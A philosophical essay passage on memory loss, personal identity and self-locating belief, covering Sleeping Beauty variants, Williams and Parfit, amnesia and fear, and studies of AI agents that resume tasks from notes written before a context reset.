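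Now suppose that the agent counts only the reward it receives itself on its own side of the reset, and that the other agent pulls with probability $p$. If it is first, pulling earns 1. If it is second, pulling earns 1 with probability $1-p$ and loses 1 with probability $p$, which averages $1-2p$. On average, it gains

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-2p) = 1-p$$

This is never negative, so the agent never prefers to hold back. It strictly prefers to pull unless the other agent is certain to pull, in which case it is indifferent. Both agents reason this way, so the only stable policy is always to pull, and the total is 0.

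An agent that counts both rewards and treats the other agent's choice as fixed gains $1-2p$ by pulling, whichever side of the reset it is on. If it is first, pulling gets it 1 but lowers the second agent's expected reward by $2p$. If it is second, pulling gets it $1-2p$ directly. So this agent doesn't need to know which side it is on, and its policy is stable at 1/2.

An agent that counts only its own reward can also arrive at 1/2 if it treats its choice of policy as evidence about the other agent's. Its expected reward is then $\frac{1}{2}p + \frac{1}{2}p(1-2p)$, or $p(1-p)$, which is greatest at 1/2. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* attributes this kind of evidential reasoning to agents that predict their own actions. The paper's example is a prisoner's dilemma between identical copies. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both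 cooperate than if both defect. A copy that expects its twin to choose as it does has a reason to cooperate.

| Rewards the agent counts | How it treats the other's choice | Probability of pulling | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | As fixed | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Both | As matching its own | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Its own | As fixed | 1 | 0 |
| Its own | As matching its own | 1/2 | 0.5 |

All four agents have the same credence about which side of the reset they are on. Only the one that counts its own reward and treats the other's choice as fixed gets a total of 0. Telling it more about probabilities wouldn't help unless it could find out which side it was on or whether anyone had pulled the lever.

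### Leaving a note

A note could tell it. Suppose the agent follows a rule of holding back if it finds a note, and otherwise pulling with probability $p$ and leaving a note if it does. If a note survives the reset with probability $s$, the expected total is $2p-(2-s)p^2$. The best value of $p$ and the total it gives are both

$$\frac{1}{2-s}$$

If notes never survive, this is 0.5, as before. It rises to about 0.67 if half of them survive and to 1 if all of them do. So even an unreliable note is worth leaving if the agent writing it counts the next agent's reward. An agent that counts only its own reward gains nothing by writing a note, although it would benefit from finding one, since pulling a second time reduces its reward by 1.

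A note helps only if the reader trusts it. The reader might trust it as it would trust its own memory, or as it would trust another person. In *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, the philosopher David Barnett answers no. He rejects the idea that memory works like a diary, which gives someone evidence about what she used to think and, through that, about the world. In his opening example, a detective concludes from the clues to a murder that Professor Plum did it. Later, when he no longer recalls the clues, he tells the chief of police. The chief has to rely on the detective's word, but if Barnett is right, the detective doesn't have to infer Plum's guilt from the fact that he once believed in it.

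Suppose someone then wipes the detective's memory, and he finds a note in his own handwriting that accuses Plum. He is now in the chief's position and has to consider whether the writer was well informed and honest, and whether anyone has changed the note. So a note to a fresh agent is testimony, even if memory isn't. Weatherson's view that memory preserves past evidence doesn't change this, because the wipe has left no memory to preserve it.

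But a reader with the same program as the writer can judge the note better than it could judge a stranger's, because it knows what sort of notes the program writes, how often they are lies and what errors they tend to contain. If the note contains a full record of actions and observations, the reader can also apply Orseau and Ring's test for false memories, though someone with a copy of the program could forge a record that passes.

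Because the writer and the newcomer run the same program, the writer is also a poor second opinion. Suppose the program reads a certain gauge correctly 90% of the time, the gauge has two equally likely settings, and the note records "high", which is also what the newcomer reads. If the errors are independent, the probability that the setting is high is $0.81/(0.81+0.01)$, or about 99%. If the errors come from a fault in the program that affects both readings in the same way, the probability is still 90%. The newcomer would learn more from an equally reliable agent that made different mistakes.

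The difference between memory and testimony also depends on where someone puts the record. If an engineer copies $h$ back into the robot's memory, the robot will carry on exactly as if nobody had wiped it. If he prints $h$ and leaves it on the table, the robot's memory contains only the observation of a printed sheet. Its program may treat the sheet as a reliable account of the robot's past, as a stranger's report or as irrelevant.

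### Trails and folded pages

An environment can store useful information even if nobody means to leave a message. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) calls an observation $o$ an artifact of another observation $o'$ if the agent can see $o$ only after seeing $o'$. In the paper's example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. When she sees the folded page, she knows that she has already seen it unfolded, so she doesn't have to remember the page number. The paper proves that a history containing an artifact can always lose at least one observation without becoming less informative about what the agent will see next.

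The definition guarantees that $o'$ happened, but not when. In slides for a talk of the same title, Martin (2026) tightens it by adding a condition on what happens in between. Neither version works if Alice has lost her memory, because the folded page may be the first thing she sees. She can infer that somebody folded it, but not that she has read that far. To apply to a fresh agent, the definition would have to refer to what has happened in the environment rather than what the agent has observed.

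Martin and colleagues tested the idea with simulated agents that learn from rewards to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. The agents see only the area immediately around them and act only on what they currently see. Their capacity is the number of weights they can adjust as they learn. When the shortest path to the goal was drawn on the grid, simple agents with 16 weights for each action collected more reward than agents with 64 did without the path. The simple agents needed at least 256 weights to reach the goal when no path was drawn.

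Martin argues that reaching a goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, which can come only from the agent or its environment. So if an agent succeeds with less, the environment must have supplied the rest. The assumption that the amount is fixed is the weak point, since a path may simply make the task easier, as a signpost does. The researchers drew this path themselves, so it recorded nothing the agent had done. Landmarks, which don't record a journey, also reduced the capacity some agents needed.

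The experiment in which an agent leaves a trail that gradually fades is a fairer test of memory. The trail improved performance at nearly every capacity, but the statistical test showed a saving in capacity only for agents with 256 weights per action. This supports the idea that an agent can use its surroundings as a record of its own past, though the evidence is weaker than for the fixed path. The agents also keep their weights between attempts, and the trail is useful because they have learned how to respond to it. After a full wipe, an agent would still see the trail but would have to relearn how to respond.

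### Language models that start again from their notes

A language model can still read after it loses its context, the text it is currently working from, because its weights were fixed in training and remain in place. For the reset argument, the weights are therefore part of the program and the context is part of the memory.

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, trained language-model agents on tasks too long for one context, such as repairing software or making six linked purchases. When the context is nearly full, or one stage of a task ends, the system prompts the agent to write a file of up to 8,192 bytes about its progress. It then replaces the conversation with the original instructions and the location of the file, which the agent has to open to see what it contains. Other files and the agent's changes to its surroundings also remain, so this is very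 close to a fresh agent in its predecessor's environment.

To find out whether the notes mattered, the researchers copied each situation just after the first replacement and continued it with the notes intact, with the notes emptied, and with notes of the same length from another task of the same type. Emptying the notes reduced the average success rate by 14.1 percentage points, and swapping them reduced it by 11.5. The largest drop from empty notes was 29.4 points, in the shopping tasks, where a later purchase may depend on a preference the customer mentioned several purchases earlier. The largest drop from swapped notes was 16.7 points, when the agent was researching a question. The averages don't show how often the agent noticed that a note belonged to another task.

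The training also helps explain why an agent would write notes, which become useful only after the context that produced them is gone. Luo and colleagues rewarded success in the whole task, and their smaller model succeeded on 54.4% of the test tasks. When they stopped the training from adjusting the model's memory-related responses, it succeeded on 21.1%, not far above the 17.4% it achieved with no such training. The full training treats what happens after a replacement as a result of the notes written before it, like the lever agent that counts both rewards.

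Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, reset the world as well. They gave a coding assistant a body on a simulated island and encouraged it to explore, but gave it no task. Every hour for thirty hours, they cleared its conversation and returned the island to its original state, so each fresh agent inherited only the files its predecessors had written, including some small programs. They then gave thirteen of these agents specific goals and compared them with thirteen others that had the same model but blank notes. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers of five blocks in an hour, compared with two of the inexperienced ones.

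The researchers then removed selected knowledge from the files of three agents and ran each edited version five times on each of four goals. One agent had recorded that throwing a rock hard enough creates new blocks. Without this knowledge, its average fell from six towers to two, which is all that the island's starting blocks allow. Its results on the other goals didn't change. Another agent's notes included a false claim that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. Without this claim, the agent built taller towers.

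The third agent had discovered that it could throw a block much higher while jumping. Without the note about this, the agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the island's highest point. But when the task was to move as many objects there as possible in an hour, it moved more without the note, probably because it went back to carrying them. So even a true note can make an agent do worse if it leads the agent to use the wrong method for the task.

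The false claim about stacking is a good example of misplaced trust in a predecessor. The agent could have tested the claim in a few seconds in any later hour, but an agent that believes a method doesn't work has little reason to try it. Still, another agent recorded that it couldn't place the rock, then later tried from higher up and succeeded.

These experiments show that written information affects what a fresh agent does, often in very specific ways. They don't show that the agent who reads a note is the one who wrote it. If a stranger had written the same words in the same file, and everything else had been the same, the fresh agent would have behaved the same way. So comparing an agent's behaviour with and without the notes can't show who wrote them, let alone whether the writer still exists.

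### One agent's memory with another's persona

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about identity in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They ran simulated societies of fifty language-model agents who could post, send messages and write their own memories. Each agent had a persona, a fixed description of its character, but all used the same underlying model. In one society, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They then created hybrids by combining its persona with the memory of each of twenty ordinary agents, and its memory with each of those agents' personas. They gave every hybrid a set of personality tests.

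Both kinds of hybrid scored about 60% of the way from the ordinary agents to the authoritarian one, and those with the authoritarian memory scored slightly closer to it. Alisch and colleagues suggest that memory may be "a second locus of agent identity", alongside persona.

The results show that both memory and persona affect an agent's behaviour, but they are harder to interpret as evidence about identity. A hybrid of an ordinary agent and the authoritarian one answers more like the authoritarian one, whether that agent supplied its memory or its persona. If the closer match determined who an agent was, identity would follow memory in the first case and persona in the second. A simpler explanation is that anything from such an extreme agent has a strong effect. The experiment can't rule this out because all twenty pairs involve the same authoritarian agent.

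The researchers also swapped the memory and conversation history of two agents in a running society but kept their personas the same. The authoritarian agent had stopped doing anything by then. An ordinary agent given its history also did nothing on the platforms over the next 24 hours, whereas it took 49 actions when it kept its own. The authoritarian agent took four actions when given the ordinary agent's history. In both cases, the agent's remarks before acting or stopping were more like the other agent's than its own.

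The conversation history may explain this apparent change of identity. Language models tend to continue a text in the way it has been going, so a long record of inactivity may be enough to produce more inactivity. Separating the effect of remembering another agent's experiences from the effect of continuing its transcript would require exchanging the agents' memories, but not their conversations, in a running society.

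Engineers who move an agent between computers need to know which copy may send messages and finish the work, even without a settled theory of identity. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define a persistent agent by its identity record, its memory and its code, and allow its owner to replace the language model that runs it. If someone copies the record, memory and code to a second computer, both copies have the same name and the same past, so the system needs a rule for which one may act. The memory may grow, but a move that silently resets it doesn't count as a valid continuation.

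By this standard, the wiped kitchen robot isn't a continuation of the old one, although it has the same code and stands in the same place. Zhao and Zhao use "identity" only in this practical sense and make no metaphysical claims. Their rule can be used to decide who should have the old robot's passwords, but they didn't design it to decide whether the new robot is responsible for what the old one broke.

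## Whether the same reasoner remains

A person about to lose her memory may wonder whether she will still exist afterwards. In *The Self and the Future*, Williams (1970) described a single operation in two ways, one that makes it seem the person would not survive and another that makes it seem she would.

### One operation, two descriptions

In the first description, two men, A and B, enter a machine that reads the information in each man's brain and writes it into the other's. The man with A's body then has B's memories and character, and vice versa. Beforehand, the experimenter announces that he will give one of the resulting men $100,000 and torture the other. He asks A and B to choose, on purely selfish grounds, which man gets which treatment.

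Suppose A asks the experimenter to pay the man with B's body and torture the man with A's, and the experimenter does the opposite. The man with B's body will remember making the choice and complain that this is what he wanted to avoid. If A had asked the experimenter to protect A's body instead, the man with B's body would remember getting what he asked for and regret his choice. It seems natural to say that the men have swapped bodies, and that A should care about the body that will have his memories.

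In the second description, A's captor says he will torture A tomorrow, and A is frightened. The captor adds that by then A will have forgotten this warning and everything else, and will seem to remember another living man's past. This should not comfort A. He can imagine waking in agony after an accident with no idea who he is, or going mad and suffering while he believes he is George IV. If he were afraid of heights, learning that he would soon lose the fear could stop him dreading a mountain top, but torture hurts whatever one believes or remembers.

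The second description covers half of the first and leaves out what happens to B. Williams connects them with six cases, each followed by the torture of the man with A's body:

1. A loses all his memories.
2. His character changes too.
3. He acquires invented memories.
4. The new memories and character match B's.
5. They come from B's brain, but B stays as he was.
6. B also receives A's memories and character.

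A clearly has reason to be afraid in the first case, and it is hard to find a later case where he should stop being afraid. The sixth case differs from the fifth only in what happens to B, so the man with A's body is exactly the same in both. If A has moved to B's body in the sixth case, the man with A's body is no longer A, and he wasn't A in the fifth case either. A must then have ceased to exist somewhere between the first case and the fifth, though none of the changes between them seems enough to end his existence.

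In the first description, an outsider has to match the two men after the changes with the two men before them, and memory and character give the neatest match. In the second, A has to imagine the changes happening to him one at a time. Williams points out that this reverses a common assumption, that people go by the mind when thinking about themselves and by the body when thinking about others. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, notes that much of the later discussion has been about what to make of this.

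The reversal depends on which of the two men the experimenter goes on calling "you", not just on the use of the word. The experimenter could also tell A, "Tomorrow you will wake in a different body and I will give you $100,000," and A would have no trouble imagining that. A could know everything that will happen tomorrow and still not know which man he should expect to be.

Perhaps there is no definite answer to whether the future pain will be A's. Williams thinks an observer could accept this, but that A couldn't form any expectation based on it. If A knew that one of five people would get hurt, he could fear that it would be him and hope that it wouldn't. But he can't imagine a pain that is neither his nor someone else's. Lawyers can settle who owns a piece of property after a complicated series of changes by making a ruling, but a ruling wouldn't help A. Williams ends by tentatively advising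 A to protect his present body. The first description was so persuasive because it presented a neat exchange, but the experimenter chose that arrangement. He could just as easily have stopped at the fifth case or made two men with A's memories.

### Memory, body, degrees and a single self

John Locke would have sided with the first description. Pomona College's *The Self and the Future* quotes him alongside Williams's case, in a passage that defines a person as whatever someone identifies as himself. Locke held that a person extends as far back as his consciousness of past actions, so A goes wherever his memories go.

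Thomas Reid replied in 1785 with the story of a brave officer. As a boy, he is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captures an enemy standard and still remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's criterion, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. These claims cannot all be true, because the first two imply that the general is the boy.

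The usual fix for the memory criterion of identity is to require only a chain of overlapping memories. The general is then the boy, because he remembers being someone who remembered being the boy. Sleeping Beauty needs a looser criterion. On Tuesday she has no memory of Monday, and on Monday Tuesday hasn't happened yet, so no chain links the two days directly. But she remembers Sunday on both days. If that shared link is enough to make her the same person on Monday and Tuesday, then Dr Evil and his duplicate are also the same person, since both are linked to the same earlier Dr Evil.

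On the bodily view, a person continues as long as her living body does. This view fits Williams's second description and gives simple answers about erasure, but its answer becomes unclear if someone replaces a large part of the body at once.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), argued that people care about identity only because something more important usually comes with it. He called this relation R, which consists of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, and overlapping chains of them, with the right kind of cause. Suppose a woman divides into two people, each as strongly connected to her as she would normally be to herself the next day. She can't be identical to both, because they are two people, and neither has a better claim to be her. But if one had died at once, she would have survived as the other, and her relation to that person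 is the same when both live. Parfit concluded that dividing is about as good as surviving, even if she is not identical to either of the resulting people.

Parfit's view undermines an argument that deRosset (2025) sets out in teaching notes on Williams. The argument's first premise is that if A can rationally hope that the man with B's body gets the money, then A is that man. The second is that A can rationally hope this, so A is that man. Parfit would reject the first premise. Orseau's attempt to infer a machine's identity from the rewards it refuses relies on a similar premise.

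The connections in relation R also come in degrees, so Parfit could say that A has less reason for selfish concern at each of Williams's steps. But Williams's difficulty remains, because even if A shares only half of his memories with tomorrow's victim, it isn't clear how he could *expect* half of the pain.

Arnold Zuboff, who devised the first puzzles of the Sleeping Beauty kind, argues in *One Self* (1990) and *Finding Myself* (2025) that all conscious experience belongs to one subject. On his view, people seem separate only because each experience leaves out the contents of the others. In one of his examples, two unconscious people exchange bodies piece by piece, and no single exchange turns one person into the other. Parfit could take this to show that identity isn't what matters, but Zuboff concludes that the two were the same subject all along.

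He also argues from probability. On the ordinary view, a person exists only because of a long series of unlikely biological events, but on Zuboff's view she exists if anyone is conscious at all. Suppose the chance of that series was one in a trillion, and she began with a credence of one in a million in Zuboff's view. If her own existence counts as evidence, that credence should rise to

$$\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-6} + 10^{-12}} \approx 0.999999$$

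A critic can reply that someone would exist and be surprised to exist on either view, so a particular person's existence supports neither. As in Beauty's case, much depends on whether the evidence is "I am awake" or "someone is awake". An argument that can raise almost any starting credence in universalism close to 1, without any observation of the world, probably rests on the wrong description of the evidence.

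The four views give these answers about the main ways of interfering with memory.

| | Erasing a day | Replacing all memories with another person's | Copying | Complete wipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locke, without the repair | Someone else lived that day | She is the other person, if the memories are genuine | Both copies qualify, which is impossible | Nobody from before remains |
| Bodily continuity | Same person | Same person | Only the original is her | Same person |
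| Parfit | Almost everything that matters remains | Very little remains in her body | Each copy has what matters | At most her character remains |
| Zuboff | Same subject | Same subject | Same subject | Same subject |

Zuboff's answer is the same in every case, so it can't help A choose. If he is right, the torture will be A's whichever man undergoes it, because everyone's pain is A's.

### Whether belief needs an answer

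In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues that people can decide what to believe without settling whether they are the same person as before. In his example, a teleporter in New York scans a woman called Pre, destroys her body, and builds two exact copies, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. If Lefty then learns something new, she can work out what to believe from her evidence without first deciding whether she is Pre. But conditionalization, as usually stated, ties Lefty's credences to Pre's only if they are the same person.

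Hedden therefore proposes that what a person ought to believe at a given time doesn't depend directly on what she believes at other times. Her past matters only through the traces it has left in her present mind. He also proposes that she should treat her own beliefs at other times just as she would treat other people's. He replaces conditionalization with a rule that fits credences to present evidence, much like prior-based updating, and he replaces Reflection with a rule of deferring to experts. A person's future self may count as an expert, as a weather forecaster may, but not on something she has forgotten, such as what she ate for breakfast. This explains, without a special exemption for forgetting, why the traveller on the mountain road shouldn't defer to the person she will be in Shangri-La.

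One might keep conditionalization and replace identity with relation R. Hedden objects that R comes in degrees, and nobody has a formula for how strongly a partly connected predecessor's credences should constrain one's own. He also doesn't see why being R-related to someone should make her opinions binding, since the relation isn't evidence about quantum mechanics or the weather. But a rule linking beliefs across time doesn't have to mention identity or R, and Schwarz's rule for people who split mentions neither. Hedden's example of Lefty and Righty is therefore a good reason to keep identity out of the rules of belief, but a weaker reason to abandon every rule that links beliefs at different times.

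Hedden also has to explain why it is wrong to change one's mind constantly. He imagines Frank, a physicist who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours without learning anything. At a conference in Frankfurt, different physicists hold the same range of views, and nobody thinks them irrational. Hedden says the physicists have different evidence, whereas Frank's evidence stays the same all day, so his beliefs should too. This explanation works only if a body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences, which Hedden accepts but many philosophers reject. If the evidence permits several views, Frank could hold a permissible one at every moment, and Hedden's theory would not count him as irrational.

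Hedden is also unpersuaded by Dutch book arguments. He compares a person who loses money through bets made at two times to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Her earlier and later selves each prefer to take their own bets whatever the other does, but both prefer neither betting to both betting. Two strangers could end up in this position without being irrational. The comparison is fair if a person's selves at different times are like strangers, which his opponents deny.

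### Beauty without a self

In *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, Builes argues that anyone who accepts Hedden's view should be a double halfer, who answers 1/2 both before and after Beauty learns that it is Monday. Meacham's rule gives the same answers.

Builes begins with accuracy, which favours a credence of 1/3 in heads if Beauty adds up her errors over all her wakings and 1/2 if she averages them. He then changes only who wakes on Tuesday after tails, by having the researchers create a duplicate and wake it instead of Beauty. If Beauty wants to minimize her *own* total error, her best credence is now 1/2, because only one waking is hers however the coin lands. Minimizing total error therefore makes her credence depend on whether the same person wakes on both days. Minimizing average error doesn't, and Builes thinks someone who cares only about being accurate now should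 minimize the average.

This defeats one argument for 1/3, but a thirder can avoid the objection by counting every waking that might be the present one, whoever it belongs to. She then gets 1/3 in both versions without appealing to identity. Builes's case for the average also assumes that heads and tails are equally probable for someone who has just woken. A thirder would give tails twice the weight of heads, and a credence of 1/3 in heads would then minimize her expected error now.

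Builes also argues that this kind of thirder, who gives extra credence to any theory with more copies of her in it, will become more confident of the many-worlds interpretation each time a quantum event could have split her. He cites the philosopher Darren Bradley's objection that the ancients could have overwhelmingly confirmed the interpretation by watching the weather. A thirder could avoid this result by counting only wakings that belong to the same person, but then identity would matter again.

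Builes shows how awkward that is with a gradual version. After tails, a surgeon replaces some percentage of Beauty's body with identical parts before she wakes on Tuesday. Suppose the correct answer is 1/3 if the Tuesday woman is Beauty and 1/2 if she isn't. At 50%, Beauty may be unsure, with credence 1/2 in each, so her credence in heads should be

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{12}$$

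If she spends the morning reading philosophy and her credence that they are the same woman falls to 1/4, her credence in heads should rise to 11/24, even though nobody should be able to learn about a coin by reading about personal identity.

Titelbaum pointed out that double halfers also face an awkward result. Suppose the researchers toss a second fair coin on Tuesday that affects nothing. When Beauty wakes, her credence that it is Monday and the first coin lands heads is 1/2. Her credence that it is Tuesday is 1/4, and the Tuesday coin then has an even chance of heads. Her credence that *today's* coin lands heads is therefore 1/2 + 1/8, or 5/8, although both coins are fair. Builes grants that this is a strong objection to halfers who want their credences to match known chances, but says that his own reason for the view is that rules of belief shouldn't refer to persons. His position is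 consistent, but a thirder's rule needn't refer to persons either, and it gives a credence of 1/2 that today's coin lands heads.

### Dropping beliefs without a reason

Critics of Hedden's view think it is too permissive. In *Don't Stop Believing*, Jennifer Carr describes a man with firm views on whether capital punishment deters crime. He learns of a study that counts against them, but his mind involuntarily discards it and he keeps his views. At each moment his beliefs fit the evidence he then has. Carr regards this as a standard example of irrationality that can't be classified as irrational by a theory that assesses each moment separately.

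Carr also describes a person whose beliefs change at random every minute. The person now says she is from Paris, but a minute ago she said Orlando, and a minute from now she will say Guelph. Her beliefs are coherent at every instant, so if all norms concern single moments, she is ideally rational. Carr thinks this person is clearly doing worse than someone whose beliefs are stable.

Hedden could reply that if a person's apparent memories change along with her beliefs, she is unlucky rather than unreasonable, like Beauty or a traveller whose memory the guardians replace. Carr compares such a person to someone who has taken a drug that makes him believe contradictions. He is doing his best in strange circumstances, but nobody would call his beliefs ideally rational. If the person's apparent memories stay the same but her beliefs change, both sides can criticize her.

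Ordinary forgetting is less of a problem for Hedden than it may seem. In an example from Schwarz, someone learns from a biologist that frogs have three livers and later forgets where she learned it. Her belief still seems reasonable, apparently because of the evidence she once had. But if she usually has good reasons for her beliefs about anatomy, the fact that she believes this is present evidence for it.

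Discarding the study is harder to explain away. Podgorski, in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, observes that people usually criticize one another for how they form, reconsider and revise their attitudes, as well as for the attitudes they hold at a time. One can therefore blame the man for how he lost the study without saying that he should now take account of something he can't recall. The same distinction applies to a person who erases a memory on purpose. Her later beliefs may be the best response to the evidence she has left, even if erasing the memory may have been a bad way to treat her evidence. Beauty isn't to blame for her memory loss, because the researchers chose the drug.

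### Pain that nobody will remember

Fear is harder to separate from identity. Some operations require the patient to stay conscious, and the anaesthetist may give a drug that prevents memories from forming. *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics* explains that conscious sedation can secure amnesia while pain relief is often incomplete. Patients who are told they won't remember the operation therefore can't tell from this whether it will hurt. Research Square summarizes an experiment that also separated the two effects, in which volunteers received painful stimulation under two sedatives. They reported less pain on ketamine than in the other conditions, whereas midazolam did more to prevent lasting memories.

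Carbonell (2014), in *Amnesia, Anesthesia, and Warranted Fear*, argues that amnesia gives patients no reason to fear the pain of an operation less. Afterwards, the patient will have no direct memory link to the person who was in pain. But beforehand she is as closely connected to that person as she would be without the drug, because she will be conscious throughout the operation, and amnesia that comes later can't weaken that connection. The amnesia does give her less reason to fear being distressed by the operation later, although patients with a gap in their memory sometimes fill it with something worse than what happened.

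The reassurance probably appeals to people because they judge the pain before it happens as they would once it was over. Parfit described a patient who wakes in hospital with no memory of the last few hours. The nurse knows he is one of two patients but can't remember which. Either he had ten hours of agonizing surgery yesterday and a drug made him forget it, or he will have one hour of it later today. Nearly everyone in his position would hope for the ten hours, preferring a life with more pain in it as long as the pain is over. Forgotten pain matters little to him once it is past, but that doesn't show how much it should matter to him beforehand.

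The patient's uncertainty is self-locating, and it matters a great deal to him. If he gives each possibility a credence of 1/2, his expected future pain is half an hour.

### Reversing a whole laboratory

When a patient forgets an operation, the surgeon's notes and the nurses' memories still record it. In *What is it like to be unitarily reversed?*, Evans considers a more thorough kind of erasure, in which no record survives anywhere. Wigner's friend enters a perfectly isolated laboratory, closes the door and measures a quantum particle. An observer outside then reverses every physical process in the laboratory, returning it to the exact state it was in when the door closed. The friend comes out with no memory of the measurement and without having aged.

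Physicists proposed this reversal as part of a theorem. Bong and colleagues showed in 2020 that three assumptions together limit the correlations between the results of several such observers. The assumptions are that nothing influences distant events instantly, that experimenters choose freely what to measure, and that an observed event is real for everyone. Quantum mechanics predicts correlations beyond this limit, and an experiment found them, although it used photon paths in place of the friends. If the prediction also holds for conscious observers, at least one assumption is false. Many people think it is the third, in which case what happened in the laboratory may have been real for the friend but not for anyone outside.

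Evans asks what the friend should feel if the experimenters plan to torture her for a while, depending on her result, and then reverse everything. He applies Carbonell's argument to conclude that she should be just as afraid as she would be without the reversal, because before the experiment she has the same psychological connection to the person in the laboratory in both cases.

This seems right if there will be pain. But a sedated patient can certainly be in pain, whereas it is uncertain whether anyone could feel anything during a fully reversible process. Evans notes that a real measurement may be irreversible, in which case the friend either can't make one or can't undergo the reversal. So her fear should depend on how likely she thinks she is to have experiences inside, and she should not fear them less because no trace of them will remain. She may even have more to fear than the surgical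 patient, since on one view Evans mentions, she would live through the same events again in reverse.

The friend is also in the position of Parfit's patient. Her state as the door closes is identical to her state just before it opens again, so she cannot tell whether the torture is still to come. Elga's principle of Indifference would give each possibility a credence of 1/2. On Müller's view of an agent as a state, she is the same agent at both moments, so there is no fact for her to be uncertain about.

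Bong and colleagues suggest that an artificial agent running on a quantum computer could play the friend. This would be the nearest thing to a practical test. The agent couldn't leave any trace in its virtual surroundings or in the machine, and Evans questions whether something that can't affect the outside world would still count as an agent. Suffering is what matters for fear, though, and it might still suffer even if it didn't count as an agent.

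### Forgotten acts and promises

Locke thought of "person" as a legal term, used to decide who is responsible for which acts. In his view, someone who has permanently forgotten an act is the same man who did it but not the same person, and shouldn't be punished for it. Locke knew that courts punish people for things they did while drunk and can't remember. He defended this practice because a court can't tell real forgetting from pretence, and he expected God to judge such people differently. If a brain scan could prove that the memory was gone, Locke would have no reason left to punish a murderer who had forgotten the crime.

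Most people would probably find it hard to accept that forgetting a murder removes the murderer's guilt, particularly if he erased the memory himself. If it did, anyone with an erasing device could commit a crime knowing that they could remove their guilt afterwards. Even if guilt survives forgetting, one can still think that a person who has forgotten an act is in a different position from one who remembers it. She can't repent in the usual way, because she has to learn what she did as she would learn what a stranger did. But once she has learned it, she can accept that she did it and make amends.

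Replaced memories are a bigger problem for Locke's criterion. Suppose B robs a bank and someone copies his memories into A, as in Williams's fifth case. By Locke's criterion, both men are now robbers, although only B robbed the bank. Locke saw that consciousness of an act might pass to someone who hadn't done it, and he relied on God's goodness to prevent the injustice. The bodily view gives the sensible verdict here without appealing to God, but in the sixth case it would justify punishing a man who remembers only A's blameless life.

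Parfit thought that what someone deserves for a past act varies with how closely they are psychologically connected to the person who did it. In his example, a ninety-year-old man who deservedly won the Nobel Peace Prize confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. Parfit suggested that the man may no longer deserve punishment. He still remembers the brawl, so the reason is the change in his character. By the same reasoning, a man who forgets committing an assault but remains violent may deserve nearly as much blame as before.

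Promises differ from crimes because someone else is relying on them. Suppose a woman borrows £100 from a friend and then loses all her memories. She does nothing wrong by failing to repay a loan she doesn't know about. Once the friend shows her the signed agreement, it would be odd to reply that the borrower no longer exists. A promise that bound people only while they remembered it would be much less useful to those who rely on it. Debts can also outlast the debtor, since an estate has to pay them after a death, so the friend can claim the money before anyone settles whether the woman is still the same person. If someone copies the woman, the friend is still owed £100, not £200, and the two copies have to agree on who pays.

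Guilt can't pass from one person to another the way a debt can. If a kitchen robot broke someone's plates before its memory was wiped, its owner may have to replace them whether or not the wiped robot is the same agent. Blaming the wiped robot would achieve nothing, since it doesn't remember the plates and made no choice about them. But it runs the same program, so if a fault in the program broke the plates, the owner has good reason to fix the fault before the robot handles any more.
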